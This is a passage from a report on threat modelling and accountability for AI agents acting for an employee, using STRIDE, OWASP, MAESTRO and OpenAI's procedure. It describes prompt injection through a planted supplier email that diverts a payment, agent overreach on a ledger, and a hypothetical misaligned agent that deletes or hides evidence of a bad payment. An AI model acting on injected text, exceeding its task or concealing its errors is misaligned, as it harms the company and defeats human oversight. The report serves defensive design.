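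Suppose a supplier's portal forbids AI agents and Alice's agent uses it through her browser. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the agent's vendor could say that Alice accessed the portal. She was acting for her company, which probably accepted the portal's terms when it opened the account, so the supplier would have good reason to hold the company responsible. Someone other than Alice should read those terms before connecting the agent.

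Anti-hacking law is also poorly suited to overreach inside the company. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't exceed authorised access by using permitted information for an improper purpose. As Ropes & Gray explain, a person exceeds it only by obtaining information from parts of the computer that are off limits to them. Overreach by definition stays within what the permissions allow, so the company must mostly rely on its own policies and narrower permissions.

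### Paying an outsider and disciplining an employee

A company can owe an outsider money even when no employee deserves punishment. In the price-list example, the supplier wants compensation and doesn't much care whether Alice or a misconfigured mail server was at fault. Alice's employer can pay the supplier and then investigate separately what went wrong.

An employee can also break a rule without causing a loss. Alice does this if she pastes her payment password into an agent that the company has banned, even if the agent works perfectly. Discipline should depend on what she knew, what she was told and what she could realistically have done. The size of the loss is a bad guide to any of these, because the same careless click might cost nothing one day and $10,000 the next.

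After paying a claim, the company may try to recover the money from the employee or the vendor. Whether it can recover from an employee depends on local employment law. A claim against the vendor depends mainly on the contract, and software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability. Before connecting the agent, the company should therefore find out whether the vendor would cover a wrong payment or only refund part of the subscription.

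Harsh discipline also makes it harder to learn from incidents. Amazon says it uses a process called Correction of Error to review incidents and learn from them, whether or not customers noticed. That process depends on engineers describing their mistakes candidly. An engineer who expects the company to call the next outage user error will be less willing to report that the agent nearly deleted something.

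### What Singapore's documents ask for

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) coordinated the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It is a scientific document with no legal force. A companion report on agents gives ten principles for managing their risks and divides the work among several parties. The most relevant duties are:

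| Principle | Whoever builds the agent | Whoever deploys it | The cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit permissions to the current task and check access before each tool call | Require fresh authorisation for actions outside the task | Provide isolated environments |
| Traceable identity | Let the agent carry proof of who authorised it and for what | Manage its credentials and renew them when the model changes | Bind credentials to a trusted environment |
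| Auditability | Record inputs, tool calls and results, and let users inspect them | Protect the logs and set up alerts | No separate duty |

Alice's employer is the deployer. Bengio and colleagues argue that governance frameworks should examine deployers as closely as developers, because deployers decide in practice what an agent can do. AWS was the builder, the deployer and the cloud platform in the Kiro outage, so it couldn't easily have blamed another company. When an ordinary business buys an agent, the business and the vendor can blame each other. The report says that no single actor can ensure an agent's reliability and security. This is true, but every actor could use it as an excuse, and naming each one's duties separately makes that harder.

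Users have a small part in these three principles. They should be able to inspect what an agent did on their behalf, and OpenAI has proposed a ledger of actions for this. The companion report also recommends clear policies for agents that outlive the session in which a user authorised them. Its principle on human oversight is that people should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, with prompts designed so that proper review is still possible.

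Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has a separate *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In the passages that Bengio and colleagues quote, the IMDA tells developers to limit each agent's tools and to enforce the limits through authentication and authorisation. It also wants organisations to extend identity management to agents to "establish who holds accountability for each agent". The IMDA makes end users responsible for using agents properly and expects organisations to support them with information and training. This too is guidance, but a court in a negligence case might consider such documents when deciding what a careful company would have done.

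Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. The Kiro outage fits this account, because requiring a second engineer to approve a production change is an old practice that AWS already knew how to follow.

### Duties in Alice's company

For Alice's agent, the company could assign the duties like this:

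| Who | Duty | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Give clear instructions within her own authority, use only the approved agent, read the exceptions she receives and report anything odd | An instruction she had no right to give, or a warning she ignored |
| Her manager | Decide which tasks the agent may do and allow time for review | Pressure to approve more than anyone could check |
| The owner of the payment system | Block unverified bank accounts, cap daily totals and require a second approval where it matters | A payment that the system should have refused |
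| The agent's named owner, probably in IT | Limit its tokens, write accurate approval prompts, keep the logs and be able to stop it | Excess access, misleading prompts or missing records |
| Senior management | Appoint these people, fund the controls and accept the remaining risk | Deploying the agent without them, and losses that nobody could reasonably have prevented |
| The vendor | Describe known failures, fix defects and meet its contract | Whatever the contract and the law allow the company to claim |

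Senior management is responsible for the last kind of loss because someone has to bear it, and the company gets most of the benefit. If managers aren't willing to accept that loss, they shouldn't let the agent make payments.

The $4,400 went to an attacker posing as the printing supplier after Alice approved a prompt that left out the new bank account. The company still owes the real supplier for the printing, so it bears the loss unless the bank can recover the money.

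Inside the company, the owner of the payment system bears most of the responsibility, because the system accepted an account that nobody had verified. The agent's owner is responsible for leaving the account number out of the prompt and for a token that allowed payments during a comparison. Alice is responsible for approving a payment she hadn't asked for. She had enough information to notice this, but it was her fifty-first prompt of the day. A conversation with her manager seems a proportionate response, and the manager should also explain why she received so many prompts.

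The employee would be more responsible if the prompt had shown the new account in bold and told her to phone the supplier, and she had clicked "allow" anyway. She would be even more responsible if she had connected her own unapproved agent to the payment system after the company told her not to. In either case, the payment system's owner would still have to explain why the system paid an unverified account.

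If the attacker's invoice had come through the nightly import instead, the team responsible for the import would have to explain the false row, and the clerk who released the money would have to explain the payment.

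## How to structure the threat model

In the $4,400 fraud, the payment system, the agent's token and the approval prompt all failed, and nobody at Alice's company was responsible for considering them together. A threat model gives people a reason to do so before the agent starts work.

Many companies seem to skip threat modelling for their agents. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that every security team they talk to has agents in production but no threat models for them. This evidence is anecdotal, and Huang has his own framework to promote, but a company that doesn't know which agents it has can't have threat-modelled them.

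### STRIDE

*STRIDE* is a checklist that Microsoft developed for software in general. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat:

| Category | Meaning | An example with Alice's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | An attacker's message to the agent appears to come from Alice |
| Tampering | Changing data improperly | Someone alters the notes the agent keeps between tasks |
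| Repudiation | Denying an action | Alice blames the agent for a change she made herself |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data | The agent emails a price list to a competitor |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | The agent runs so many searches that the file store slows down for everyone |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | The agent finds a former colleague's password and uses it |

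*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes STRIDE as a good starting point that needs significant additions, because it has no categories for attacks on machine-learning models and handles autonomous behaviour poorly.

For a delegated agent, the bigger gap is overreach, such as the $180 ledger correction that Alice never asked for. A reviewer could file this under tampering, but the ledger accepted the change from an identity that was allowed to make it. If the reviewer asks whether the agent can gain a permission it lacks, the answer is no, and the reviewer removes the threat from the list.

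One fix is to measure elevation of privilege against the task authority instead of the permissions. Any use of a right that the task doesn't call for then counts as elevation, including the $180 correction. The reviewer has to know what the task is to apply this test, but STRIDE doesn't require anyone to write it down.

A threat modeller usually draws a system as processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, then checks each for threats. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, also argues that STRIDE breaks down because an agent can be all of these at once, and because one process may treat the agent as a trusted insider while another should treat it as a possible attacker. For instance, the treasury team's payments agent should distrust a request from Alice's agent, which may have just read a stranger's email. "Breaks down" seems too strong, though, because a reviewer can draw the harness,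 the saved notes, the incoming emails and the agent's identity as separate elements. This takes longer, but the six questions still apply to each one.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a list of risks for agents on 9 December 2025, with more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The launch post for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names all ten entries (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The examples here are invented.

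| Entry | What it could look like in Alice's office |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | Text in a supplier's email redirects the agent |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent edits the ledger during a comparison |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent passes its full access to a helper agent that needs one file |
| 4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities | An update to the mail connector copies messages to an outsider |
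| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script attached to an invoice |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false account number in the agent's notes resurfaces next month |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | A forged message asks the treasury team's agent to pay |
| 8. Cascading failures | A wrong exchange rate spreads from the ledger into forty payments |
| 9. Exploiting human trust | A polished explanation persuades Alice to approve a bad payment |
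| 10. Rogue agents | The agent conceals a payment that went wrong |

The OWASP list covers more harm without an attacker than STRIDE does. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* names ambiguous prompts and excessive privilege as causes of tool misuse, as well as poisoned inputs. The list's third entry also closely fits delegated agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's summary of that entry, traces the risk to identity systems built for human users.

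Some entries in the list are causes and others are consequences, so one incident can match several. The $4,400 fraud was a goal hijack that also exploited Alice's trust in the prompt, so a company that counts incidents by entry would count it twice. The list also has no entry for an employee who uses the agent dishonestly, and no method for using the ten risks to make a decision about a company's own agent.

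### MAESTRO

MAESTRO, which Huang proposed on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog in February 2025, does have a procedure. The analyst breaks the system into seven layers, looks for threats in each and then for threats that cross layers, rates their likelihood and impact, plans responses, and keeps monitoring. The layers are:

1. the foundation model
2. data operations, such as databases and document retrieval
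3. the software framework for building the agent
4. the infrastructure it runs on
5. evaluation and monitoring
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the rest
7. the ecosystem in which agents meet users, applications and each other

MAESTRO's most useful feature is probably its search for cross-layer threats. In Huang's example, an attacker gets in through a weakness in the infrastructure and plants bad data in the agent's store, which corrupts the model's next update. Three teams that each checked only their own layer could miss this attack.

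Huang lists about 50 threats by layer. Many of them concern whoever builds or trains the model, such as attempts to copy it or to find out what data it learned from. An accounts department that rents its agent can ask the vendor about these but can't do much else. Most of the threats also begin with an attacker, and even the "tool misuse" entry describes an agent that someone has manipulated. The layers barely cover Alice or the difference between what she is allowed to do and what she asked for.

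### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's guide suggests using the existing STRIDE framework with MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attackers' methods. ATLAS covers attacks on AI. The guide advises modelling small parts before the whole. A company would start with the agent's credentials, then move on to the software and hardware the agent runs on, the gateways that check its requests, and the tools it can call. For each credential, the team asks what an attacker could do with it and what would limit the damage.

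OpenAI's guide then lists eight classes of failure to test. Six roughly match OWASP entries. OWASP has no separate entry for the other two, which are disclosure of sensitive data and tampering with controls or audit records. OpenAI's list lacks OWASP's entry on exploiting human trust. Companies can add it, since OpenAI calls its classes illustrative, and they should, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

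The threat model should connect the task, the inputs that can influence the agent, the authority it can use, the controls, and the people accountable for serious effects. This structure comes closer to what Alice's company needs than the other frameworks do, but OpenAI says little about how to describe a task whose steps nobody knows yet.

### What respondents told the US government

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* set aside flaws that agents share with other software and asked about malicious data, models with deliberate backdoors, and models that do damage even though nobody has tampered with them, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective. It also asked whether any established security practices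 might be inappropriate for agents.

In May, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting.

A roundup of more than 80 of the filings, by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, gives a better idea of where respondents saw gaps:

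- *Identity.* Respondents treated NIST's digital identity guidelines as the right foundation, but incomplete for agents.
- *Records.* Splunk and two research organisations said that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped.
- *Injection.* Several companies wanted at least one fixed check outside the model, because they didn't consider the model's own resistance sufficient.
- *Incidents.* Anthropic and Microsoft said that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

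Two organisations cited prompt injection attacks that beat models' defences more than 90% of the time. Newer models do far better in published tests, but the 90% figure came from attackers who had adapted to the specific defence they faced, which is a harder test.

US federal agencies have since partly filled the gap on incidents. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits on its task or people's ability to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that switched off its own logging to finish a task sooner could qualify, even if its permissions allowed that. A $180 ledger correction probably isn't significant enough. The document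 is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate very capable agents, but it says it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

The respondents chose to write in, and many of them sell agents or security products, so the filings aren't a survey of practice. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several firms were promoting their own agent identity designs as the foundation of a future standard.

### Whether the old methods are enough

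OpenAI thinks the largest change is in how people use traditional frameworks. If they treat the agent as an actor inside the company, not just a service that calls a model, the established questions mostly work. Similarly, the most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a parallel one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI developers, points out that a badly configured system can turn a small manipulation into a wide breach, and calls unsafe configuration a foundational lesson of traditional cybersecurity.

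Companies already work this way. In a survey of over 300 security professionals, respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*). This may only be because their companies had already paid for the existing tools.

Huang, by contrast, argues that an agent's independent decisions are hard to anticipate with the older frameworks, which often leave out goals that drift from their purpose. Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, a software trade association, told NIST that fixed policies are hard to enforce when agents switch between tools, and that agents are hard to control with rules because they are unpredictable. *Agent Security RFI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that many of the questions are old but argues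 that companies now have to trust a system's judgement as well as its execution, and that the field lacks mature frameworks for this.

BSA's point is stronger when applied to predicting what the agent will do than to limiting what it can do. A payment system can pay only verified accounts, regardless of how the agent arrived at its request. That control would have stopped the $4,400 fraud, and it would work just as well if a confused clerk had made the request. Rules are less effective when harm comes from a combination of permitted steps, such as reading a confidential memo and then answering a supplier's email.

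Tallam adds a reason to change the method slightly. The paper separates attacks, in which an adversary has to get malicious content into the agent's path, from authorisation failures in normal operation, such as those caused by an outdated team membership. A perfect defence against injection would not prevent these failures, and a method that starts by asking who the attacker is would tend to miss them.

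A company that already uses STRIDE can keep it if it also draws the agent as an actor, writes down the task and considers harm that could happen without an attacker. The procedure below does all three. Most of its steps come from OpenAI, but their order and the list of causes are this report's synthesis.

### State the task and who answers for it

OpenAI's threat model starts with the authorised task, and each serious effect has a named owner. For Alice, the task might read: "Compare suppliers' invoices with the ledger and list the differences. Do not edit the ledger, send messages or pay." Including the prohibitions is this report's synthesis, but a reviewer can test them.

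Nobody can write a threat model for every request Alice makes, so the company could group her requests into a few types, such as comparing records, finding documents and drafting replies, and model each type once. A request outside those types would need a new grant. The nightly import needs only one description, which stays accurate until a developer changes the code.

The owners are the people who already have duties for the agent, such as Alice, the agent's named owner and the owner of the payment system. If a serious effect has no owner, the team has found a problem before it lists any threats.

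### Draw the data flow and the path of authority

OpenAI wants the finished model to show both. For the original arrangement, in which the agent uses Alice's session, a rough version is enough:

```
Data:       supplier -> mailbox -> harness -> model -> harness -> ledger, mail, payments
Authority:  company  -> Alice   -> session -> harness -> ledger, mail, payments
```

The supplier appears only in the data line, and Alice appears only in the authority line. The two lines meet in the harness, so a supplier's text can become a request with Alice's authority there. An independent boundary is needed somewhere after that point.

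The drawing should also mark which parts the company runs itself. If the vendor operates the harness, OpenAI holds the vendor responsible for isolating customers from each other and protecting any credentials it stores. The company still decides what access to delegate. For the import, both lines run through code the company can read, and both end at the same table.

### List the inputs and the effects

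OpenAI asks which low-trust inputs can influence the agent's plan or choice of tools. It helps to write down who can change each one, which is a synthesis:

| Input | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Alice's request | Alice, or anyone who has taken over her computer |
| Email and attachments | Anyone with her address |
| 40,000 shared files | Every colleague with editing rights |
| Invoice descriptions in the import's table | Suppliers, through the import |
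| The agent's saved notes | The agent, including during a task that an email has steered |
| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever maintains the tool |
| Messages from colleagues and other agents | Their senders, and whoever influenced those agents |

Shared files may be a surprising source of risk. If 300 colleagues can edit them, then 300 people can put text in front of an agent that can pay suppliers, and few of them would realise that a file comment can do this.

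The next list contains the effects the agent can complete before anyone else makes a decision. As a useful shortcut, Tallam cites Bhattarai and Vu's warning about combining untrusted inputs, privileged data and the ability to act externally. Alice's agent has all three, but the import cannot act externally.

The list should include combinations of actions, because actions that are harmless on their own can together violate a policy. Tallam describes tests of an attack that breaks a legitimate-looking request into subtasks of this kind. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

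### Consider seven causes

For each serious effect, the team asks how an outsider, a colleague, the employee, an error, overreach, a compromised component or a misaligned model could cause it. This list combines Anthropic's four causes with the backdoors and compromised software that concern NIST and OWASP, and adds two groups of insiders, colleagues and the employee, that those lists tend to leave out.

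The causes can overlap, so the team shouldn't spend long arguing about where a threat belongs. The list is meant to keep the team looking for other threats after it has discussed prompt injection, which most people will mention first.

Compromised components are easy to underrate because the company has usually approved them already. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and recommends blocking any new capability until the owner has reviewed it.

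A misaligned model is difficult for another reason, since nobody at Alice's company could sensibly estimate how likely it is. They can do without an estimate by asking whether each control would still work if the agent were trying to get round it. An instruction in the prompt would fail that test, and so would a log that the agent can edit. The payment system's list of verified accounts would pass, as long as the agent can't change it or persuade Ben to change it.

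### Choose the boundary and plan for its failure

Each threat needs an independent boundary, but one boundary rarely covers every threat. Tallam cites a study of tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. No single defence addressed more than 34% of the threats the study identified, while a combined design addressed 91%. These are percentages of the threats listed, so they don't measure how many real attacks each defence would stop.

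The team then tests the boundary. OpenAI recommends putting malicious instructions inside otherwise useful material and following the attempt through to the affected system. Alice's company could send her a test invoice that contains planted instructions and a new account number, then check that the payment system blocks the payment, because a test that ends when the agent ignores the instructions covers only the model.

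The company also needs evidence of what the agent did and why. STRIDE treats a person's ability to deny an action as a threat, but LINDDUN, a privacy framework that Huang also reviews, lists *non-repudiation* as a threat because people can be harmed by records they can't deny. A company that models only security can miss this conflict and will probably keep too much of what Alice types.

The plan for stopping the agent should name someone who can stop it at any hour and list the tokens and downstream jobs that person must check. OpenAI suggests drills that simulate a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. NIST, NSA and CISA add that responders should verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume.

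The last item is a list of changes that reopen the threat model. OpenAI includes new tools, wider data access, more autonomy and a different environment for running the agent. A new version of the language model also belongs on the list. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* reports that a more accurate model can be equally or less consistent than its predecessor, partly because it has more ways to approach a task. Tallam's examples of drift suggest adding changes in Alice's role and in who can edit her shared folders. Small changes like these may never trigger an alert, so a fixed review date is also sensible.

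### The completed model for Alice's agent

The threats below assume that the agent starts with all of Alice's access. The boundaries are limits that the company would add.

| Cause and threat | Independent boundary | Evidence | How to stop it | Review when | The import account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outsider:* a planted email leads the agent to pay a new bank account | The payment system pays only accounts that a person has verified by phone | The email, the tool call and the account number | Freeze the agent's payments and call the bank | The payment system or verification process changes | Can add a false invoice but can't pay it |
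| *Colleague:* Ben asks the agent about a contract he can't open | The file store allows only what both Ben and Alice may open | Who asked, which file the agent opened and where the answer went | Remove the agent from the chat channel | The agent joins a new channel | Takes no requests |
| *Employee:* Alice inflates a friend's invoice and blames the agent | A second person releases any payment above its purchase order | Her instructions, and tool calls in a log she can't edit | Suspend her access and the agent's | Her role or payment limit changes | She can email it a false invoice, as an outsider can |
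| *Error:* the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names | The payment system matches payee, order and amount | The invoice and the tool call | Hold the payment and check similar ones | The model or invoice format changes | A bug can repeat one error on every similar invoice |
| *Overreach:* the agent edits the ledger during a comparison | The ledger accepts only a read-only token for comparisons | Her request and the refused call | End the task and revoke its token | The company adds a type of task | Can't edit existing rows |
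| *Compromised component:* a mail connector copies messages to an outsider | The network blocks unapproved addresses | The connector's version and the network log | Disable the connector for every agent | The connector's maker releases an update | A bad software library could falsify rows, or leak the folder if the network allows it |
| *Misaligned model:* the agent deletes an email that would reveal a bad payment | The mail server refuses deletions, and another system keeps the log | A copy of each record, sent as the agent works | Shut it down from outside the harness and revoke its tokens | The vendor changes the model or reports new behaviour | Contains no model |

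The payment system can handle three of these threats by checking the payee, the order and the amount. If the company can afford only one improvement this year, those checks are a good candidate. They won't protect the price list, so the company would still need limits on where the agent can send files.

Some risk remains even if everything in the table works. A genuine supplier with a verified account can still plant text that leads to an overpayment within the purchase order, perhaps by claiming to have delivered goods that never arrived. Alice can also approve a bad draft reply. Senior management is accountable for any resulting losses.

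The import's column is shorter because a developer settled most of these questions in advance, but the account still needs a threat model. The worst entry may be the bug, because the import will make the same mistake every night until someone fixes the code, whereas Alice's agent might confuse two suppliers once and get them right the next day.

### What a small error rate adds up to

In MAESTRO, the analyst rates how likely each threat is. Nobody has reliable figures for agents like Alice's, but invented figures can show how the number of agents changes the problem.

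Suppose Alice's agent takes 200 actions a day and one action in 10,000 does harm. The agent will then do harm once every 50 days on average. There is a 37% chance that Alice will see nothing go wrong over 50 days, and she could reasonably conclude that the agent is safe.

If 1,000 employees have such an agent, the company suffers 20 harmful actions a day. A boundary that stops 90% of them leaves two a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days. To allow only one every 20 working days, the boundary would have to stop 99.75%.

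The invented agent gets 99.99% of its actions right. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that researchers at Princeton asked for 99.9% to 99.999% reliability in critical infrastructure, and the agent is within that range for a single action. But over a day of 200 actions, its chance of doing no harm falls to about 98%.

The 90% is an average over different kinds of harm. A boundary on payments might stop every transfer to a stranger but no misdirected files. The company could tolerate the two actions that remain each day if they were wrong dates in a ledger, but two leaked contracts a day would be disastrous.

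### Why agents fail together

Whether the agents' failures are related doesn't change the average of 20 a day, but it strongly affects how much the number varies from day to day.

Let *n* be the number of agents, *p* the chance that any one of them does harm on a given day, and *ρ* the correlation between any two. The variance in the number of agents that do harm is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

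With 1,000 agents and *p* = 0.02, independent failures give a standard deviation of about 4.4. On most days there would be between 10 and 30 failures, and the company could staff a team to deal with them. A correlation of 0.01 between failures raises the standard deviation to about 14.7.

In the extreme case, all 1,000 agents fail on one day in 50 and none fail on the other 49. The average is still 20 failures a day. The boundary also can't be relied on to stop 90% of the attempts on that day. Agents that fail for the same reason will often attempt the same action, so the boundary may stop all 1,000 attempts or none.

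Agents at one company can fail together in several ways. Suppose all 1,000 consult a shared page of payment instructions, and an attacker changes the account number for a large supplier. Every agent that pays that supplier then reads the same false number. If the agents share a model, text that misleads one of them will probably mislead many of the others. A model update can also make many agents fail at once, without an attacker. For instance, the new version might treat "settle this invoice" as permission to pay, when the old one only marked the invoice as ready.

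There is only thin evidence that a second vendor's model would fail on different days from the first. The Princeton filing finds that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score similarly on measures of reliability. Models with similar scores don't necessarily make the same mistakes, but the finding gives a company little reason to expect a second model to solve the problem.

A false page of payment instructions could fool a thousand employees as well as a thousand agents. But the employees would read it at different times, some would ring the supplier to check, and the first to notice the problem could warn the others. Agents could finish all the payments before anyone read the warning.

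A company with many agents needs limits on the whole group as well as on each agent. For example, the payment system could cap the total that all agents send to one supplier in an hour, no matter how many employees they act for. Incident responders should be able to suspend every agent that uses a particular model, connector or document, so they need records of which agents use each one.

The company can also try a new model on 20 agents for a week before giving it to the rest. At the invented rate, those 20 would do harm about twice in five working days, so the trial couldn't reliably detect a doubling of the error rate. But it would quickly reveal a fault that affected nearly every agent, while the other 980 employees' agents were still running the old model.
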